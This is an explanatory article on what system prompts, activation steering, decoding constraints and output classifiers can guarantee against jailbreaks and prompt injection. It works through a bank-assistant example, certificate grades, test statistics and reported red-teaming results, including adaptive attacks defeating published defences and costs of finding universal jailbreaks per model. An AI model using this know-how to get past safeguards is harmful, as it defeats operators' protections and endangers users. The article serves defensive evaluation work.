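# What Inference-Time Controls on Language Models Can Guarantee Against Adversarial Inputs

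## Four ways to control a language model while it runs

A language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text it receives as input. An inference-time control shapes the model's behaviour while it runs, without changing the weights ("inference" means running a trained model). The main kinds are system prompts, activation interventions, decoding constraints and output classifiers. Companies use them to keep a chatbot on topic, to make its output fit the format another program expects, and to stop it from helping with crimes.

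A control that works nearly all the time may be good enough for ordinary users. An adversarial input, however, is one that somebody chose to make the system break its rules. Because attackers look for the cases where a control fails, a high average success rate gives little assurance against them. How much a control can guarantee against such inputs depends heavily on where it acts in the generation of text.

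### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, often 100,000 or more. The model turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using the tokens before it. The vectors computed in these layers are the model's activations. The model uses the final layer's vector for the last token to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

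A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability of coming next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a positive setting that makes the choice more or less random. With $T=1$ and a toy vocabulary of three tokens scoring 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities come to 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to an input $x$ is therefore a product, $\prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$.

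Softmax gives every token with a finite score a probability above zero. So a control that only pushes scores up or down can make an unwanted answer very unlikely, but it can't rule the answer out. To rule it out, something has to take the token off the list before the draw, which amounts to setting its score to minus infinity. (Many systems do drop the lowest-ranked tokens at each step, to improve the prose. That rule is blind to what the tokens mean, and an attacker's input can change the ranking.)

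### One request to a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant on a language model. Only the bank's staff may grant refunds, and the assistant must never promise one. A customer types, "Why did you charge me £35 last week? I want it back."

The bank's software first puts a system prompt in front of this message, which is a plain-language text that describes the assistant's job and rules. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a prompt for a "helpful financial assistant" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The bank's version would include a sentence about refunds. The model receives the bank's tokens followed by the customer's as one sequence, and the bank's sentence works the same way as the customer's, by changing the activations and through them the scores. The bank's sentence doesn't remove any tokens from the vocabulary. *Robotics-Inspired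 Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) accordingly classes prompting as control before decoding, and concludes that a prompt can request a behaviour but cannot guarantee it.

An activation intervention changes the model's internal vectors as they pass through the layers. In its simplest form, the operator replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The bank might find $v$ by comparing activations on replies that make commitments with activations on replies that don't, and then steer the model away from commitments. The remaining layers process the edited vector, and the model scores its vocabulary as usual. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that steering needs the model's hidden states, and that its directions come from a fixed calibration set and must carry over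 to other prompts. Many operators don't have access to the hidden states. A bank that rents a model over the internet would usually have to ask the provider to do the steering.

A decoding constraint acts after the model scores the possible next tokens and before one is drawn. Suppose the bank's software requires each reply in JSON, a standard format made of named fields, and the field "action" may hold only "explain" or "pass to staff". When generation reaches that field, the constraint deletes every token that could not lead to one of the two permitted values, and softmax shares the probability among the tokens that remain. The field therefore can't contain "refund", whatever the customer typed. The Outlines library, one of the examples in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, compiles formats of this sort into decoding procedures that guarantee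 valid syntax. But the reply also has a free-text field for the message the customer will read, and the constraint would allow "we will return your £35" there because it is valid JSON.

Other methods at this stage reweight tokens without deleting any. SafeDecoding, reviewed in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, compares the model's probabilities with those of a lightweight "safety expert", a version of the same model with extra safety training. It then raises the probabilities of the tokens that the comparison identifies as safe. SafeDecoding works on the same scores as the JSON constraint, but it can't guarantee that the model never picks an unsafe token, because softmax gives every token that hasn't been deleted a probability above zero.

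The last control is an output classifier, a second program, often another language model, that reads the reply and estimates how likely it is to break the rule. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the system withholds the reply. For the bank, this is the only one of the four controls that examines the sentence the customer would see, but it can pass a promise in unusual wording or block a harmless explanation of the refund policy. It also requires extra computation. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which argues for intervening on activations, describes the extra model as a burden, especially when the system has to catch a bad answer and then generate a better one.

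Developers can respond to a classifier's flag in different ways. When the AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some topics to a less capable model; according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Developers can also leave the answer unchanged and send the flag to a human reviewer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have the model itself assess each conversation just after it has responded. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates measure agreement with another classifier, which makes errors of its own. The user already has the reply by the time the model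 assesses the conversation, so the check helps find misuse but cannot prevent that instance of it.

Some classifiers take activations as their input, which can make them look like activation interventions. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, describes a monitoring system at OpenAI whose classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every sampled token and escalate anomalies. The system does not change the activations, so for the purpose of guarantees it belongs with the classifiers, and the relevant measure is its error rate.

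### Training, and systems that combine controls

Training-time methods change the weights. Developers filter the data a model learns from, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that people prefer. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, similarly distinguishes model-level safeguards (data filtering and post-training) from deployment-level ones (monitoring and access control). The effects of training carry over to every product built on the weights, whereas the bank can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon. People who can alter the weights can undo some of this training. NIST lists attacks that fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. Someone who runs their own copy of a model can avoid inference-time controls even more easily, by leaving them out.

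Nearly every commercial system uses both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a defence that combines model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that developers typically layer several mitigations rather than rely on any single one. Layering is sensible engineering, but it makes test results hard to interpret. If the bank's assistant refuses to promise a refund in 990 of 1,000 attempts, the refusals may be due to the system prompt, the model's training or the classifier, and the total doesn't show which.

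Two Anthropic products offer something close to a controlled comparison of safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents them as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Because the weights are identical, any difference in what the two will do in those fields comes from the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers its tests of the previous version, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of such requests on the claude.ai website, so the same weights can produce different results depending on the prompt. The card is not entirely consistent about what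 it tested, describing Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and no safeguards in another.

Results also go out of date. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. A block rate from June no longer described the system users had by mid-August, although the model's name had not changed.

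Multiplying the failure rates of the parts also doesn't reliably give the failure rate of a combined system. If the model breaks the refund rule on 10% of hostile inputs and the classifier misses 10% of violations, the combination fails on 1% of hostile inputs only if the two failures are independent. Inputs that defeat the model may also tend to defeat the classifier, in which case the figure could be anything up to 10%. NIST warns that the failures of detection systems may be correlated with those of the models they monitor.

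### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Either the customer or a third party can attack the bank's assistant. The customer may try to talk the assistant into promising the £35, at the bank's expense. This is a jailbreak, an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A third party can attack without speaking to the assistant. To explain the charge, the assistant looks up the account's recent transactions, and whoever sent a payment could write its reference line. If that line contains text designed to redirect the assistant, the text is a prompt injection, which a third party plants in material the model reads in order to change what the model does for its user. The likely victim of this attack is the customer.

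Both work because, as NIST explains, a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes part of what a visitor typed into a form. The system prompt, the customer's question and the payment reference are all tokens in one sequence, and no marking on them guarantees that the model will treat them differently.

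Writers disagree about what "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" mean. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer, insists that they are different attacks. He defines prompt injection by the combining of trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking as subverting the safety filters built into the model itself. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a blog note, reproduces these definitions. On that view, the customer who argues the assistant out of the bank's refund rule is using prompt injection, because the rule is in a prompt the bank wrote. NIST usually calls planted text "indirect prompt injection" and treats jailbreaks as attacks by the system's main user. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy had misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection.

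Sorting attacks by who wrote the hostile text is more useful for guarantees, because that determines how much of the input the attacker controls. A jailbreaker writes the whole user message, whereas an attacker who writes a payment reference controls only one short field. The bank knows in advance where that field will appear and can design its software accordingly.

### What the attacker can see

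Attackers also differ in what they can observe. Some have full access to the model's weights, which NIST calls white-box access. Anyone has this access when a developer publishes the weights. These attackers can compute the activations and scores for any input. They can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the score of a chosen output, and use them to search for a hostile input by optimisation. They can run this search on their own machines, where no provider counts the attempts.

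An attacker with scores-only access sends inputs to a hosted model and gets back token probabilities along with the text, so even a failed attempt is informative. If a change of wording raises the probability of the unwanted reply from 0.1% to 0.2%, the attacker knows to keep the change. An attacker with answers-only access would most likely see a refusal both times and couldn't tell the two attempts apart, so the search is slower, though still feasible. NIST reports that recent techniques can succeed against ordinary classifiers, which don't write text, with relatively few queries, typically under a thousand. Providers can withhold scores and limit queries, but this also restricts honest users who want them.

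These levels of access overlap. Hostile inputs found on an open model can transfer to a closed one, so an attacker who sees only answers may be able to use the results of white-box work. Answers can also reveal the system prompt. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The bank should therefore assume that a determined customer knows what its prompt contains. An adaptive attacker is one who knows how a safeguard works and designs inputs against it, and this can include someone who sees only answers.

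### The question in exact form

"Is the assistant safe?" is too vague to prove or to test. A claim that one could check has the following shape. Let $X$ be a set of inputs, $\varphi$ a property of the output, $\delta$ a permitted probability of failure and $A$ a list of assumptions. Then, provided that $A$ holds,

$$\text{for every } x \in X:\quad \Pr[\text{the system's output on } x \text{ satisfies } \varphi] \ge 1-\delta .$$

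The probability is taken over the random draw of tokens (and any randomness in the control itself) after the attacker has picked $x$, and is not averaged over customers. For the bank's decoding constraint, $X$ is all possible inputs, $\varphi$ is "the action field holds one of the two permitted values", $\delta$ is zero, and $A$ is the condition that the constraint's code is correct and the reply doesn't break off halfway. The property the bank cares about is "no sentence promises a refund", and the argument for $\delta = 0$ does not apply when $\varphi$ is that property.

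The assumptions have to cover the attacker's resources, including how many tries they get, as well as what they can see. If their best input has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working on each try and nothing limits retries, 1,000 independent tries have a 63% chance of at least one success. For each control, we therefore ask which inputs and which property its guarantee covers, with what probability it holds, and under which assumptions.

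## What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee is a claim of the form just described that states all four parts: the inputs $X$, the property $\varphi$, the permitted probability of failure $\delta$ and the assumptions $A$. The specification is the exact statement of the property. The threat model consists of the assumptions about what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. Changing any of the four parts can turn a strong claim into a weak one, often with little change in the wording.

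The bank's claim that its action field never holds "refund" is strong because it covers anything a customer might type. If the claim covers only 500 messages that the bank's testers wrote, it guarantees nothing about other messages. If it allows a 1% chance of failure on each request, a bank with 100,000 requests a day could have 1,000 failures a day. If the property becomes "the reply contains no rude words", the claim no longer concerns refunds. If it assumes that customers give up after one try, it doesn't apply to anyone who tries twice.

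The choice of inputs alone can matter greatly. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. The claim that Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection is therefore fair for the coding environment but badly wrong for the graphical interface.

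### Five grades

The table lists five grades of claims about safeguards, roughly from strongest to weakest. In it, $Y_x$ is the system's output on input $x$, and $\varphi(Y_x)$ means that the output has the required property.

| Grade | Logical form | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Certain for every input | $\forall x:\ \Pr[\varphi(Y_x)] = 1$ | The action field never holds "refund" |
| Bounded for every input | $\forall x:\ \Pr[\varphi(Y_x)] \ge 1-\delta$ | Whatever the customer types, the chance of one particular forbidden reply is at most one in a billion |
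| Certified within a radius | $\forall x'$ with $d(x,x') \le r:\ \Pr[\varphi(Y_{x'})] \ge 1-\delta$ | The safeguard still blocks a known hostile message after any change of up to three words |
| Error rate on a fixed distribution | $\Pr_{x \sim D}[\varphi(Y_x)] \ge 1-\delta$ | On messages like last month's, at most 0.1% of replies promise a refund |
| Record of failed attacks | $\varphi(Y_{x_i})$ held for $i = 1,\dots,n$ | Twenty testers tried for a week and got no promise |

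A certificate is a proved statement that a property holds for a stated set of inputs, possibly with a bounded probability of failure. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) gives one that caps the probability of a given answer for every prompt. Other certificates cover only inputs whose distance $d$ from a particular input $x$ is at most a certified radius $r$, where $d$ might count changed words. Within that radius, the property fails with probability at most $\delta$, so it is certain when $\delta$ is zero. Smoothing methods, which run a model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt, are one way to get certificates within a radius. These certificates don't cover an attacker who starts from a message far from $x$.

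One paper can make claims of different grades. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a program that computes bounds on a model's risk for each individual prompt, and those bounds are certain. For a whole population of prompts, *BEAVER* instead makes a statistical claim about a fixed distribution, based on a sample of 300 prompts per task. Its privacy test counts a prompt as risky if the model would output an address from the leaked Enron data with a probability above 10%. *BEAVER* concludes, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in that population were risky for each of five models.

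*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) uses a finer scale for verification methods, from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and level 9 includes sound bounds on the probability of failure as well as proofs that it is zero. Some of the middle levels are for searches that would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Full coverage is very unlikely for language models, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible inputs of just 20 tokens.

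### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers send the bank's assistant 3,000 messages and see no promise of a refund. The failure rate may still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run of $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

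because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 3,000 trials the bound is about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is standard in medicine, where, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for estimating the highest plausible risk of a side effect that no patient in the trials had.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact version of this calculation to a model's answers to one fixed prompt. Its two-sided interval leaves 2.5% in the upper tail instead of 5%, so 3,000 clean answers would give an upper bound of 0.12%.

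News reports often read more into a clean run than the rule supports. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* rests its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent draws, the upper bound is 2.3%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 independent tries would get through about 90% of the time. (Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 is, by Anthropic's account, its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. The arithmetic for 129 clean scenarios is the same for any model.)

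Independence is a strong assumption here. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that when a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) finds more attacks, they may be the same attack repeated. If the bank's 3,000 messages were 30 attacks in 100 nearly identical versions each, the number of independent trials would be closer to 30 and the bound closer to 10%. The bound also assumes that the testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no adverse events. If the bank's reviewers miss half of all promises, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

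### Repeated attempts

Even a correct bound of 0.1% per try is weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each try independently succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. This formula gives the earlier figure of 63% for 1,000 tries at 0.1%. So the bank's clean run of 3,000 messages does not rule out an attacker with a better than even chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries.

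*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeated sampling on five openly available models. The researchers asked each model 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

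Real attempts often don't follow the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for an older model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rates were lower probably because some cases are vulnerable to almost any attack while others resist nearly all of them, so most of the later attempts are made on hard cases. A defender can't rely on this difference, because an attacker can often choose an easy case. Attackers who learn from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts.

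At the scale of a commercial service, the required failure rates are too low to establish by testing. Emde and colleagues estimate that an operator who handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one bad reply a year needs a bound of around $10^{-9}$. One failure a year is one in about 315 million requests, and establishing that rate with the rule of three would take three years' worth of traffic without a single failure.

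Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get round this by extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then fit a curve to how the largest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but the method assumes that the queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and the misuse experiments included only attackers who do not adapt.

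### When the attacker picks the inputs

The rule of three bounds the average failure rate over the distribution the tester sampled from, and an attacker has no reason to sample from that distribution. If one message in every 1,000 always makes the assistant promise a refund and the other 999 never do, the average failure rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who knows one of those messages succeeds on the first try.

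The general case is just as bad. If an input $x$ makes up a share $w$ of the test distribution, an average failure rate of at most 0.1% implies only that the failure rate on $x$ satisfies

$$p_x \le \frac{0.001}{w}.$$

For any input with a share below 0.1%, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the bound does not restrict the failure rate on that input. An attacker can choose such an input, because a strange string of characters found by optimisation has a share of practically zero in any collection of customers' messages. Testing ten times as many ordinary messages would give a tighter limit on the average failure rate, but the failure rate on that string would still be unrestricted.

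Angell and colleagues found that inputs can differ this much even when nobody is trying to attack. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful questions in 25 ways each, then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. Rewording could shift the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Deliberate search is even more effective. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%.

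### The specification gap

A proof that covers every input removes this weakness, but only for the property in the proof. Suppose the bank wants its assistant never to write the word "refund". During decoding, its software blocks every token that would complete the word. The reply starts without the word and no step can add it, so no reply contains it, whatever the customer typed. This claim is in the top grade, with $\delta = 0$.

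With the word "refund" banned, the assistant can still write "we will return your £35 on Friday", but it can't write "only our staff can grant a refund", which the bank would like it to tell customers. The harm comes from what a sentence commits the bank to, and many sentences promise a refund without using the word. This difference between the property that was proved and the harm people want to prevent is the specification gap. The ban might stop most promises to ordinary customers, since most probably use the word, but an attacker would aim for the other phrasings. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law: a stand-in for harm may track it well in normal situations but stop tracking it under optimisation.

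Research on certificates has the same gap. In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues define an answer as harmful if it contains any of three listed terms. When a prompt asked for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, one of the answers counted as harmful warned that hacking is illegal and then named a tool for general network tasks. Detailed instructions that used none of the three terms would not count as harmful. The bounds are mathematically sound, but they apply only to whether the listed terms appear.

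A richer specification is hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues take the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, and point out that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend in complicated ways on many different facts about the world. People also disagree about borderline cases. Developers can instead let a classifier define the property, so that $\varphi$ means "the classifier does not flag this reply". This definition is exact enough for a proof, and the specification gap then consists of the classifier's mistakes.

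The gap is much smaller where the harm can only happen through a formally defined output. If the bank's payment software acts only on the action field, a proof about that field comes close to a proof that the assistant can't pay out money by itself, though it doesn't cover a promise the assistant makes in the free-text message.

### Vacuous certificates and trivial safeguards

Some certificates are true but carry no information. "The probability of a harmful answer is at most 100%" holds for every system. *Lumos* (2025) contains less obvious cases. It certifies language-model systems by computing lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe answer, and the experiment used 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks for each of ten prompts. On one prompt, the bounds were 0 and 0.87 for Llama-3.2-3B, and 0 and 0.21 for Qwen3-4B. A lower bound of 0 is vacuous as an assurance of safety, because a model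 that never answers safely also satisfies it. Qwen3-4B's upper bound is informative, however, because it means the probability of an unsafe answer is at least 79%.

A certificate can also be vacuous because it covers too few inputs or relies on unrealistic assumptions. For example, a certificate with a radius of less than one word covers only the original prompt, and one that assumes customers never use punctuation covers hardly any real conversations.

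A useless safeguard can earn the top grade. A program that answers "I can't help with that" to every message is certain never to promise a refund, whatever the input. Every guarantee should therefore be reported with its false refusal rate, the share of acceptable requests or answers that the safeguard blocks. Less extreme safeguards involve the same tradeoff. Emde and colleagues note that the threshold in their method affects both the strength of the certificate and how well the system separates acceptable answers from off-topic ones. Anthropic reports that its model Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refuses more requests that it should accept. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluation company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in early tests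 of Fable 5.

The false refusal rate is itself an error rate on a fixed distribution, and here that grade is appropriate. Honest customers aren't searching for messages that the safeguard will wrongly block, so an average over their messages is a reasonable description of what they will experience. (A saboteur who wants the assistant to stop working is another matter.)

### Bridges, cars and ciphers

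A guarantee in four parts need not be absolute, so it is fair to ask for one even if no branch of engineering offers absolute guarantees. It can allow failures, as long as it bounds them, and it always has assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes even formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system, as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It cites the safety standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors as models for quantitative risk bounds, but says current methods cannot yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

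The bridge comparison is flawed because an attacker, unlike traffic or weather, searches for the weakest point. An attacker deliberately changes the conditions under which a failure rate was measured, but even unintended changes can invalidate the rate. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing intervention, and infer a failure rate of probably less than one per million miles. That estimate is generous, since the rule of three gives an upper bound of three per million miles at 95% confidence. They point out that the inference could also fail if human drivers grew used to such cars and became more aggressive around them.

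Cryptography is a closer comparison, because cryptographers design for opponents who adapt. As Nasr and colleagues explain, formal security properties typically cover all possible attackers who satisfy a set of computational assumptions. A typical theorem has the form

$$\text{for every attacker } B \text{ with running time at most } t:\quad \Pr[B \text{ breaks the scheme}] \le \varepsilon ,$$

on the assumption that some mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, is too hard to solve in roughly that time. The proof is a recipe for turning any successful attacker into a program that solves the problem. If nobody can solve the problem within the budget, nobody can break the scheme within it either. The theorem doesn't depend on which attacks the designers thought of, though it does depend on the hardness assumption, which may turn out to be false.

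The budget $t$ includes repeated attempts, which are far less likely to succeed against a cryptographic key than against a language model. Someone guessing a random 128-bit key a trillion times a second for ten billion years would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. The bank's attacker, with a 0.1% chance per try, needs about 700 tries for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

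Cryptography has a specification gap too, since a proof about a cipher offers no protection against an employee who gives away the key. But its central properties are defined exactly. A common one is that an attacker who chooses two messages and sees one of them encrypted can hardly do better than chance at guessing which it was. "The reply does not help with a crime" has no comparable definition. An attack can also require substantial resources without being cryptographically hard. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as true complexity-theoretic security if an attacker can overcome it in 24 hours with a cluster of GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

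## What failed attacks show about a safeguard

For many safeguards the only evidence is a record of failed attacks, the lowest of the five grades. How much a failure shows depends on how likely the testers were to succeed if the safeguard had a weakness. Suppose the bank thinks there is an even chance that some message can get its assistant to promise a refund. It hires testers who would find such a message 10% of the time if one existed, and they find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that one exists is now

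$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 47\%,$$

so the bank has learned almost nothing. If the testers would have found the message 95% of the time, the same failure would bring the probability down to about 5%. In both cases the bank receives a report of "no successful attacks".

### Static and adaptive testing

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks against the safeguard, usually ones that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive test, the attackers know the safeguard's design and revise their inputs based on the system's responses. Adaptive testing applies the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that designers should assume the attacker knows everything about the system except the secret key.

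Nasr and colleagues followed this principle when they attacked the 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They also allowed themselves a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computation it took to break. In three of their methods, a program proposed inputs, scored the results, and used the scores to propose better inputs. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 participants.

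Defences that rely on prompting did very badly against automated attacks. Spotlighting marks off parts of the input with delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a standard static set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. A third prompting defence, RPO, uses optimisation to find a protective prompt, and two automated methods beat it 96% and 98% of the time. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them.

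Training a model on known attacks, which is not an inference-time control, gave similar results. Static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.

The researchers also tested four filters that screen text for attacks. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. It had access to each filter's confidence score, which a bank's customer normally wouldn't. But the contestants, who had only limited feedback, produced hundreds of successful attacks against the filters, so hiding the scores would probably not have been enough.

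One experiment measured how much an attacker gains by knowing the design of MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt and checks whether it takes the same actions. The attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one largely on the benchmarks its inventors had used. They warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable, and PIGuard's 71% may reflect a harder benchmark rather than a better filter. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) complain that most evaluations report only the success rate and ignore whether an attack works again when repeated, or on other models, both of which matter to an attacker.

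When an adaptive attack fails, the safeguard may still have a weakness. According to Nasr and colleagues, the most that an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Their own automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A tester who used only the automated search would have missed weaknesses in almost a third of the scenarios. In the bank's calculation, if testers with a 69% chance of finding a weakness found none, there would still be a 24% probability that one exists.

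### Hours of expert work

Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked research defences one at a time, but companies combine several. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two years of attacks by government testers on complete commercial systems. In every system they tested, they found a universal jailbreak, which is one reusable strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

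This record should change the prior used in Bayes' rule. If a new system has a 99% chance of having a universal jailbreak before testing, and a team that would find an existing jailbreak 95% of the time finds none, the probability that one exists is still 83%. It makes more sense to assume that a jailbreak exists and ask how much work it takes to find.

The UK AI Security Institute measured how long an expert took to break the safeguards of two models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. The older model took 10 minutes and the newer one more than seven hours, a ratio of about 42. With one reported time per model, luck could account for much of this difference. If the time to find a jailbreak varies like the waiting time for a random event, that ratio is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio anywhere between about 1 and 1,600. Better evidence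 of progress is that the testers broke the older model with a publicly known attack but had to invent one for the newer model.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this testing, Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. A developer can therefore truthfully report a large improvement in biology for a model that anyone with some experience can break on another subject. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models were hardly more robust in a public attack contest, where capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the difference between models to how much effort a company puts into its defences. Davies also expects attacks to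 become more sophisticated as defences do, which would make an hour of expert work in 2025 hard to compare with an hour in a later year.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, published a leaderboard that measures robustness in dollars. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500. The team tested these attacks on four models, using harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

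To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If a combination worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 more. They then tested the combinations that passed this second round on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
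|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on querying the model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. This overstates the result, because Timm and colleagues counted jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and neither kind of search found any against Grok 4.5 that were universal in biology.

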